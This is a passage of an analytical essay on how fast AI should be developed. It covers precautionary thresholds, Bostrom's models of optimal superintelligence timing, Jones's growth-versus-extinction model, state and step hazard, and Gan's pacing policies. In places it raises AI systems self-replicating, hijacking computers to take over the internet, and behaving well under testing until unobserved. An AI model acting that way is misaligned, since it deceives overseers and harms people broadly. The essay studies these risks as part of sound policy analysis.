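Defenders of the principle answer with a threshold, either a probability below which people agree to neglect a threat or a standard of evidence. The bioethicist David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as a known mechanism or a close precedent. A standard of evidence suits the principle better, because people can apply it when they have no probabilities. Taleb and colleagues would object that a lack of observed harm doesn't rule out hidden risks, which is a fair point about new systems. But if the lack of a known mechanism never counts in an activity's favour, the principle has to treat an asteroid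 that only superintelligence could stop as seriously as any other threat.

Investigation can move a threat below the threshold. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them examined the mechanism and found ignition very unlikely, though they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and scientists now know that ignition was impossible. Häggström sees a similarity to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and also called for further research. The physicists could check their mechanism against well-understood theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do.

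McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, points out that a threshold for taking precautions with AI systems that might be able to suffer is of little use if the margin of error around the estimate spans it. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have the same problem, unless the threshold is low enough that nearly all of them are above it. Precautions could also become stricter gradually as the evidence grows, so that a small error about the evidence would cause only a small error in the policy.

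Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, adds a problem of scope. Each release of a slightly better AI system may bring clear benefits and add too little risk to reach the threshold, while all the releases together may far exceed it. The principle may not even permit a ban when applied to single releases, but it would probably recommend caution when applied to the whole series. She doubts that politicians will choose the wider scope, given how they have handled climate change. Regulators could avoid the problem by limiting the total risk from all releases, but they would then need probabilities again.

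### The taxi and the sick passengers

Häggström opens his paper by imagining that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise for a ship. The annoyed driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Anyone sane would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has a greater duty of restraint because nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, far more is at stake, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people at risk.

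Critics of the comparison can start with the second difference, which concerns the benefits as well as the danger. Saving five minutes is worth almost nothing to healthy passengers. But suppose one of them is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. A 1% chance of killing all four people in the car means an average of 0.04 deaths, so the jump is worth it if arriving five minutes sooner raises the patient's chance of survival by more than about 4 percentage points. If all four were equally ill, a gain of about one point each would be enough.

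People who favour fast AI development say that humanity resembles the sick passengers, since everyone alive will otherwise die, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Aaronson defends his 2% partly by arguing that other dangers threaten to destroy us anyway and AI might save us from them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks delay does no harm, but it doesn't by itself justify a large risk. On the earlier assumptions that AI would end all deaths and that only people alive today count, a year's delay is as bad as a 0.75% risk of extinction. If waiting would remove the danger, a 1% risk is then worth taking only if it saves more than about 16 months. A 10% risk, the low end of Häggström's estimate, would have to save more than 13 years.

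Consent in the taxi example is harder to carry over to AI. Four people can each agree to a jump, but if every person on Earth had a veto, no large project would go ahead. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A majority vote would let the sick passengers outvote the healthy ones, or the reverse.

### Whether the principle favours a middle policy

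The weak version doesn't favour a particular speed. It rules out uncertainty as a reason not to act, but a government could accept it and still choose full speed because it fears a cartel or a rival country. Its reference to cost-effective measures suits moderate policies, and McClelland notes that precautions for possibly conscious AI are only supposed to be relatively cheap. But the moderation comes from the limit on cost, and anyone who thinks extinction is likely will ask why that limit should be low.

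Versions of the precautionary principle that aim to rule out catastrophe tend to support extreme positions. Under maximin, a verified worldwide halt is better than pacing if only the halt rules out extinction, and if neither does, maximin gives no reason to choose pacing. Taleb's argument also counts against taking a smaller risk of the same kind, since a small risk of ruin, repeated, still ends in ruin.

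Precaution does lead to a middle policy when harm depends on the dose. Toxicologists often take an exposure that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people, to allow for what they don't know. The resulting limit is above zero but far stricter than the animal data alone would suggest.

Steel's efficiency requirement extends this to other cases, because it selects the least costly policy that meets the safety target. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, the risk started at 20% and each year of safety work removed about 63% of what was left. Reducing the risk to 10% takes about eight months, to 1% three years, and to 0.1% a little over five years. These are all moderate delays, and a stricter target only makes the delay longer. But if safety work can never remove 5 of the 20 points, no delay reaches 1%. Meeting that target then requires a ban, though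 a delay can still meet a 6% target.

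## How long to delay: models of the timing of superintelligence

Steel's procedure starts from a safety target already chosen. A timing model instead calculates the target by weighing the remaining danger against what people lose by waiting. The most detailed timing model for AI is in Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom had by then spent more than two decades arguing that humanity should take the risk of its own extinction more seriously.

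Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, in reply to writers who liken it to Russian roulette. He thinks the roulette comparison wrongly assumes that people who refuse to play are safe, when about 170,000 people die every day. The patient in his comparison has severe heart disease and will probably die within months without the operation. The patient can postpone it and hope for a more skilful surgeon, but may die first.

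Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch a superintelligence immediately or never do. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence that does what people want would cure aging, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

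(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever x is below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 98.6%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and didn't improve them, the limit would be 33%.

This model has no middle option, so it can't be used to determine how long to wait. It also doesn't show that a 97% risk is worth taking if safety work could reduce that risk.

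### Launching later

Bostrom's second model lets people wait while safety work makes the launch less dangerous. Until the launch, each person has a chance m0 of dying each year, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, the chance falls to m1, or 1/1,400. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p0 and falls along the diminishing curve used earlier, to p0·e^(−rt) after t years. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk a year, r is about 0.105. Expected remaining life is then

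(1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year and whom a launch would have saved. (There is also a tiny correction for the year of ordinary life that waiting guarantees.) The two balance when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), so the best delay is

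t* = ln[p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]/r.

If the risk is already at or below that level, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of it each year. Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%, which takes 9.4 years. At that point, another year of work would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a launch would have had an 81% chance of saving them, so the expected loss from waiting is also about 2%. Waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

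The table gives the best delay for some of the other cases Bostrom considers, a few of which he describes as perhaps unrealistically extreme.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | none | never launch |
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none | 58 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
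| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

As in the earlier example with diminishing returns, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, and the longest delays are best at rates in between. If progress is 1% a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves unless the danger is extremely high. At 90% a year, most of the safety work is done after a year or two. Never launching is best only if safety work achieves nothing and the risk is above 97%.

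The delays are mostly short because, in the model, 2.5% of people lose their chance of living for centuries with every year of waiting. The exact length of those lives matters much less. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, replacing Bostrom's 1,400 years with an unlimited lifespan shortens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1. The formula therefore doesn't support a LessWrong commenter's objection that almost everyone should launch immediately if Bostrom had picked a million years, though Bostrom agreed that he had picked his number "somewhat arbitrarily". Shorter lives would make a bigger difference, and if superintelligence added only 20 years, the best delay would be about 19 years.

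The death rate is a more serious weakness. Bostrom represents a remaining life of 40 years by a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The model therefore overstates deaths over the next few years by about a factor of three, since most people alive today will die decades from now. With a rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a delay of about 20 years in the same example. The right answer for people alive today lies between 9.4 and 20 years, because their death rate will rise as they age.

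### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

Some people care less about benefits the further away they are. Discounting future years at 3% a year usually lengthens the best delay, because it reduces the value of a centuries-long life more than the value of the next few decades. It also makes never launching the best choice in more cases. If safety work achieves nothing, a person who discounts at 3% should never launch at any risk above about 44%, compared with 97% without discounting.

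Bostrom then allows for life after the launch to be better as well as longer, which shortens the delay. The next table assumes that safety work removes 10% of the risk a year.

| What people value | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life becomes twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
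| The same, but ten times as good | none | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| Twice as good, with extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The effect of discounting on the delay depends on how much better life is after the launch. If life gets no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the delay in the 50% case from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people also dislike waiting for the improvement.

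But no improvement in life, however large, justifies launching at once in the 50% case. Even if life after launch would be infinitely good, the best delay at a 3% discount rate is about 3.6 years, because waiting improves the odds of surviving the launch.

The last row of the table allows for people valuing an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom assumes a mild form of this caution, based on studies of how people value their health. On his figure, a person should accept the coin flip if winning multiplied their remaining (discounted) life by more than about 2.6. Many people would refuse that gamble too, and they should want longer delays than the table gives.

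The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the model without discounting, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left should want a launch after about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost 13 years. People whose lives are miserable have less to lose and more to gain from a launch.

Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people gain most from haste. He considers the opposing view that people who reach about seventy have had a full life, so policy should protect the young. He replies that old age seems to have little to offer mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most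 one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work may not proceed at a steady pace. Bostrom expects moderate progress until people have built an AI system capable enough to become a superintelligence, because researchers can't yet study the system that matters. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He assumes safety work then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

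Suppose the system is five years away, and work until then removes 5% of the risk a year. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the best policy is to pause for about nine months once the system exists. At a 50% risk the best pause is 1.3 years, and at 80% it is 2.2 years.

Many of the pauses in Bostrom's tables last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because he assumes that progress slows down at those points. If the easy work took three years instead of one, many of the pauses would be longer. The model shows that a pause should end when its returns fall sharply, but it contains no evidence about when that will happen.

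Bostrom also considers speeding up the first stage. In the 50% case, the best choice is to skip the five years, build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch. Under his assumptions, the launch would come five years sooner but carry a 26% risk instead of 20%. He summarizes the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It resembles Amodei's view that people needed today's models before a slowdown could teach them much, though Amodei now wants to slow down before anyone builds a superintelligence.

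In another version, people don't know how dangerous the system is and learn from safety tests as they work. The best policy is then a rule for responding to the tests, like the adaptive speed limit, instead of a fixed date. Testing can lead to more caution or less. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk at launch. People are better off in both because they launch sooner when tests go well and wait longer when tests go badly.

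All of these models assume that someone can choose the date. Bostrom lists many ways an attempted pause could go wrong. For example, it could drive the work to less careful countries or into the military, or become permanent. He most favours a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he says the current lead is only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need an agreement between rivals, and Bostrom thinks government-enforced agreements carry more of these dangers.

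### When future people count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion, calculating that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If humanity survives, it might spread through the galaxy and last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny part of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the 2003 calculation gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live. *Astronomical Waste* also noted that people who care only about those already alive have more reason to want speed.

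The 2026 formula can show how much this choice matters. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, waiting is a loss only if another disaster destroys humanity first, because new people replace those who die in the meantime. Suppose other disasters have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and superintelligence would end this danger. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by the same reasoning the best time to launch is when it reaches 0.001/(0.001 + r), or about 1%. That takes about 38 years instead of 9.4.

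People who value their own lives could still want a much longer delay if they also give some weight to future generations. A LessWrong reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reprogrammed its basic model to find the best delay if people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay would reduce life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,000 and the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, the best delay was at least 28 years in every case.

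One commenter doubted that people care that much about future generations, citing falling birth rates and *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues. Most of the 2,507 people they surveyed in Britain and the United States didn't think human extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. But more of them did when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. This suggests that people's first answers are a poor guide to how much they would give up for the future after thinking about it.

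### Growth against extinction

The benefit in Bostrom's model is longer life. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), starts with higher consumption. In his simplest model, an AI system raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year. People decide how many years to run it before turning it off and keeping the gains.

Jones values a year of life at about six times a person's annual consumption. Running the system for another year therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10%, so continuing is worthwhile at first. But as people get richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, so the expected loss grows. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

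How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. At γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. At γ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter, and at γ = 3 to an eighth. The second and third columns of the table show this model's results.

| γ | Best time to run the AI | Total risk of extinction | Acceptable one-time risk, same death rate | Acceptable one-time risk, death rate halved |
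|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | 36% | 59% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% | 1.9% | 27% |

With the same technology, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 40 years to less than 5 when γ rises from 1 to 2. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 12% of a year's consumption, so people should turn the AI off immediately at all three values of γ.

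Jones also considers a single gamble, after which the danger is over. The last two columns apply that idea, assuming that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, that people discount the future at 1% a year, and that 1% of them die each year. At γ = 2, the acceptable risk is about 5%. Even unlimited consumption would raise it only to about 7%, because well-being in this model has a ceiling that people are already close to. But if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because an extra year of life, unlike an extra dollar, isn't worth much less to a rich person.

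This explains much of the difference between Bostrom and economists who find almost no risk acceptable. Growiec and Prettner based their 0.28% limit on the value of consumption, while Bostrom's 97% comes from the hope that superintelligence will cure aging. People who disagree about how fast to develop AI may therefore disagree mostly about what it will do for medicine.

Jones later estimated that spending 15.8% of GDP a year on AI safety could be justified, and this estimate also depends on the value of life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a virus that threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population.

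Spending on safety also changes how long people should wait. In Bostrom's model, if the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is 19%. If extra money raised that yearly rate to 50%, the best delay would fall to 3.9 years and the risk at launch to about 3%. People who want an early launch and people who want a safe one therefore both have reason to fund safety work.

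### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Much of the criticism concerns the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also be read as the expected share of people who die. A LessWrong commenter noted that, under the simplest model, it would then also be better to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, a trade almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom's gamble, a 97% chance that everyone dies, is worse than that trade for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

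Bostrom replied that the model shows only that a launch raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is "acceptable", and that it ignores how people share the gains and losses. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to develop. His reply is fair to the simplest model. But in the later models, launching at a risk of about 20% is still the best choice in many cases, and the commenter's comparison applies to that figure too.

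Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the choice of moral view decides the result in advance. If only people alive today matter, and only AI can save them from death, he says, then they should gamble heavily on AI. He argues that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything on tiny chances of immortality. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the calculation leaves out much of what existing people want, including that their children be happy and that the world not end.

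Bostrom answered that he was examining one part of a complicated moral question, and that this was not the view he would "all-things-considered endorse". He suggested it might be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which different ethical theories each have some influence. On children, he pointed out that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. That doesn't address the wish for the world to continue, which he said belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk that he might never write.

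Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and disown it when people object, and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. Bostrom does say that the paper supports no particular policy, but he ends it with a slogan that people can easily quote as one. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient decides whether to have surgery, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would decide for everyone, including those who would refuse. Bostrom replied to a similar point from Kulveit that people can analyze a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but the surgery comparison then supports only the claim that waiting has a downside, not that anyone has the right to launch a superintelligence.

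Other objections challenge the assumption that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. DaystarEld, a LessWrong commenter, noted that Bostrom admits a breakthrough against aging could considerably delay the best launch date, yet never estimates how likely one is. By the basic formula, if ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best delay in the 50% case would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. Another commenter suggested freezing people's bodies or brains in the hope that later technology could revive them, which would let people wait without giving up their chance at a long life.

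Bostrom agreed that progress in either area would justify a longer wait. He thinks current freezing methods have a decent chance of working but hardly anyone will use them. He also thinks research on aging has been slow. He hopes AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and takes this as a reason to pause late instead of now. He gave no probabilities, so DaystarEld's objection stands. If a government believed these models, it would have good reason to spend heavily on aging research, whatever it decided about AI.

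Someone else worried that a model that counts only living people would postpone the launch forever. If the best delay is three years today, it might still be three years when a new generation runs the model next year. This doesn't happen in the basic model, where it is best to launch when the risk falls to a certain level. A year later the risk is lower, so the remaining delay is two years.

### The kind of middle these models support

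Delays of a few years fall between racing and a permanent ban, but that isn't why they are sometimes best in the models. If safety work achieves nothing, the choice is between launching now and never launching. If the risk starts at 5%, the best delay is zero or a few months at every rate of progress in the table. A delay of several years is best only when the danger is large and people can reduce it at a useful speed.

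"Swift to harbor, slow to berth" combines full speed with a complete stop, so the pace is never moderate. The total delay looks moderate only when the two stages are added together. Someone who used Bostrom's models to defend a steady slowdown would have to explain why a year of safety work is as useful now as it would be once the system is finished.

As on the earlier diminishing curve, people who disagree about the starting risk should all stop waiting at the same remaining risk, here 19% with 10% yearly progress. If anyone finds a way to measure the risk as the work goes on, these people can settle how long to wait. But they can't settle a disagreement about values by measuring the risk. Given the same 50% starting risk and the same rate of progress, a person who expects life after the launch to be ten times better, and who discounts the future, should wait about 4 years. A person who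 cares only about whether humanity survives should wait about 38 years.

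## Whether slowing AI partway reduces the danger

In Bostrom's basic model, AI harms nobody until the launch, and the people who die during the wait die of ordinary causes. But AI systems already exist, and some can do damage while researchers work on safer ones. In his earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom drew a distinction that covers this.

State hazard is danger that builds up for as long as a given capability exists. For example, the longer a system that can attack computer networks runs, the more likely it is to attack one at some point. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a higher capability, since nobody knows how a new system will behave until it exists. It depends on how far the technology advances, not how fast.

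Suppose developers make four more advances over 18 months. Each advance carries a 3% chance of catastrophe, and each month of living with the systems carries another 0.5%. Adding the chances slightly overstates the total, but it's close enough:

4 × 3% + 18 × 0.5% = 21%.

If developers slow down so that the same four advances take 30 months, the total is

4 × 3% + 30 × 0.5% = 27%.

Slowing has increased the danger, because it adds a year of state hazard without changing the step hazard. It helps only if people use the time to make the systems safer. Suppose they pause for the extra year before the first advance and spend it on safety work. The pause adds 6 points of danger, so to reduce the total, the work has to remove more than 6 of the 21 points that follow (about 29%). If it removes half of them, the total falls to 6 + 10.5 = 16.5%.

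Any proposal to slow AI has to pass a test of this kind. Gan gives a general form of it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If developers resume exactly the path they would have followed, a pause reduces the danger when

m × A > w,

where A is the danger still to come, m is the share of it that a month of safety work removes, and w is the state hazard of a month's wait. In the example, the first month has to remove more than 0.5/21, or about 2.4%, of the danger ahead.

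Under Gan's assumptions, whether pausing makes people safer doesn't change from month to month, because safety work shrinks A and w in the same proportion. If the first month helps, every further month does too, until the developers run out of lead over their rivals. A medium-length pause is therefore never the safest choice in this model, though it may be the best one once people count what they lose by waiting.

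### What the extra time would be for

In these terms, Amodei's case for pacing is that m has become large since 2023. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The extra year or two he hopes for would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

He expects w to rise soon. Nobody was hurt in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he's right, a month of waiting adds less danger now than it will in a year, when people will be living with more capable systems.

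Anthropic has begun to show what a company does with extra time. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January for its next generation of models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay helped the company move people into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 further technical staff are moving to safety work, including several of the most senior people who had been making models more capable.

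This is evidence that a company can use extra time for safety work, but not of how much danger that work removes. Closing security holes makes it harder to steal a model or misuse the company's systems, but it does less to ensure that a much more capable model will pursue the goals its developers intended.

### How much time the proposals buy

During the 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law, companies could keep training new models, using older ones to help. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times saw the difference between the two waiting periods as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with one another and satisfy investors.

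Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the legal wait would delay the arrival of an AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. The delay grows by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work, as the table shows. The table's last column applies Gan's rate of 8.3% a month to the danger still to come and leaves out the state hazard that builds up during the delay.

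| Measure | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Later danger removed at 8.3% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 4 weeks | 8% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 26% to 35% |
| The "year or two" Amodei hopes for | 12 to 24 months | 64% to 87% |

The delays in the first two rows are medians of wide ranges. They generously assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The percentages are even less certain, because the 8.3% comes from a guess. A laboratory that also moved more people and computing power into safety would do better than the last column suggests. Even so, the legal wait by itself would provide at most five of the 12 to 24 months that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, though he would let a government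 agency lengthen the wait substantially.

The six-week delay to pretraining may take up a large part of a company's lead and still make almost no difference to when dangerous systems arrive. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though the group thinks its model slightly understates this effect.

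These small numbers are one reason the AI Futures Project wants a pause first, then a deal with China. The group estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing. Only an agreement between the two countries could give people more time than that. A pause would help the negotiations and, while it lasted, eliminate step hazard, leaving only the state hazard of today's systems.

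The weakness of this plan is that a pause uses up the American lead. If the talks failed, the United States would have less of it left for the careful stretch just before superintelligence, when Bostrom expects a month of safety work to achieve the most. The success of Lifland's fallback, a slow resumption, would depend on how much of the lead the pause had used and on whether the United States could slow China down.

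### A car in the fog

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. When Amodei first called for pacing, Häggström described it as slowing to about 50 km/h, though he thought the driver needed to stop. After seeing the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85 km/h.

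He also calculates that if six more generations of models bring AI to the point of no return, and AI makes no progress during each 14-day wait, people gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. This is higher than the AI Futures Project's estimate of about four weeks, which allows for the work companies would do with older models while they waited.

The best reply to the picture of a car heading for a cliff is that a slower car can stop in a shorter distance. A driver who takes a second to react and then brakes hard needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. If the driver can see 40 metres ahead, slowing to 50 keeps the car from going over the edge, but slowing to 85 does not. If the driver can see only a metre or two, the car goes over at any speed above a crawl. So a partial slowdown of AI can reduce the danger nearly as much as a stop or hardly at all, depending on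 how much warning people get.

Amodei has reason to think people can see some way ahead, because the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident gave a warning before any catastrophe. Häggström can answer that a more capable system may recognize tests and behave well until it no longer has to, in which case people would reach the edge without warning. Amodei's point also doesn't show that driving at 50 km/h is better than stopping. The driver would need a reason to keep moving, such as a sick passenger or another car that will reach the edge first and drag everyone over with it.

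### Learning first, then catching up

Gan models a much larger slowdown. The model runs from when AI has fully automated software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task, which takes 18 months at full speed. As in his minimax-regret model, half of a laboratory's computing power goes to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when systems are most capable and improving fastest.

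The regulator promises to keep the monthly danger from each of three companies below a ceiling of about 1.6%. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. This deadline represents the threat of a rival that could overtake the laboratory after about a year.

Gan finds a policy that keeps both promises, which he calls "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and makes no capability advances. It then follows the original development path, exactly a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken half of it a year earlier takes only an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety research.

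The final step is the hardest to make safe. Without any safety research, the danger at that point would be about 114 times the ceiling, half of it state hazard and half step hazard. If safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the year of learning cuts the danger about sevenfold and the research done while catching up cuts it by another factor of 16, which is just enough to bring it down to the ceiling. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period is then 8%, compared with 2% under the main scenario's assumption.

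This leaves customers with nothing from the laboratory for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13% of the value of its services over five years, but 100% over the first two. The five-year figure is smaller because services in the later years would be far more valuable. If the regulator could be sure that safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a version with a smaller loss would be enough. The laboratory would learn for seven and a half months and then keep serving customers while it caught up. This would reduce the value of its services over five years by 4.1% and leave an 8% chance of catastrophe.

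The 75% is an assumed input to the AI Futures Project's illustrative scenario. Gan notes that a group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Comparing 8% with 75% therefore shows how far the policy would cut an assumed danger, but neither number is a forecast.

The answer also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. If it is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. Between 57% and 69%, Gan could not determine whether one can. If safety research achieves nothing, a cap on capability research that delays the final system by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, purely by adding state hazard.

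A rule that made laboratories use older models for their research, as Amodei's waiting period does, would raise the risk by 16.8 points, because most of the added time would come late, when the systems are most dangerous. That figure is for Gan's version of the rule, which uses models 21 months old. Amodei's wait is only 60 to 90 days, so its effect should be much smaller. Even a small increase is a concern for anyone who doubts that companies would use the added time well.

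The timing of a delay matters too. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it, because the first systems aren't very dangerous to live with and the laboratory can then use its extra computing power to get through the dangerous later stages faster. This result assumes that rushing adds no danger of its own. The AI Futures Project, however, worries that computing power left unused during an international agreement could lead to very fast development when the agreement ends.

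Two other assumptions in the model favor the policy. The first is that what researchers learn from weak systems protects people fully against strong ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value as systems became stronger, the policy would need safety research to be more productive than it is in the scenario. Amodei's comparison of 2023 models to bacteria implies that such knowledge can lose nearly all its value. The second assumption is that the regulator can measure the monthly danger. Lifland thinks regulators can't avoid contested judgment calls given the current science of risk assessment.

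A ceiling by itself would be a weak guarantee of safety, even if everyone obeyed it. A laboratory that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would face a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay has low risk figures because it stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### Whether partial safety makes the failure worse

Gan assumes that safety research never does harm. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that it might. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so anyone who cares about her should refuse.

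Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present a puzzle, an argument that people shouldn't make AI safer, and invite readers to say which of its four premises is wrong. The first is that a serious AI failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be. The third is that safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when that failure happens. The fourth is that nobody should do something they expect to make things worse.

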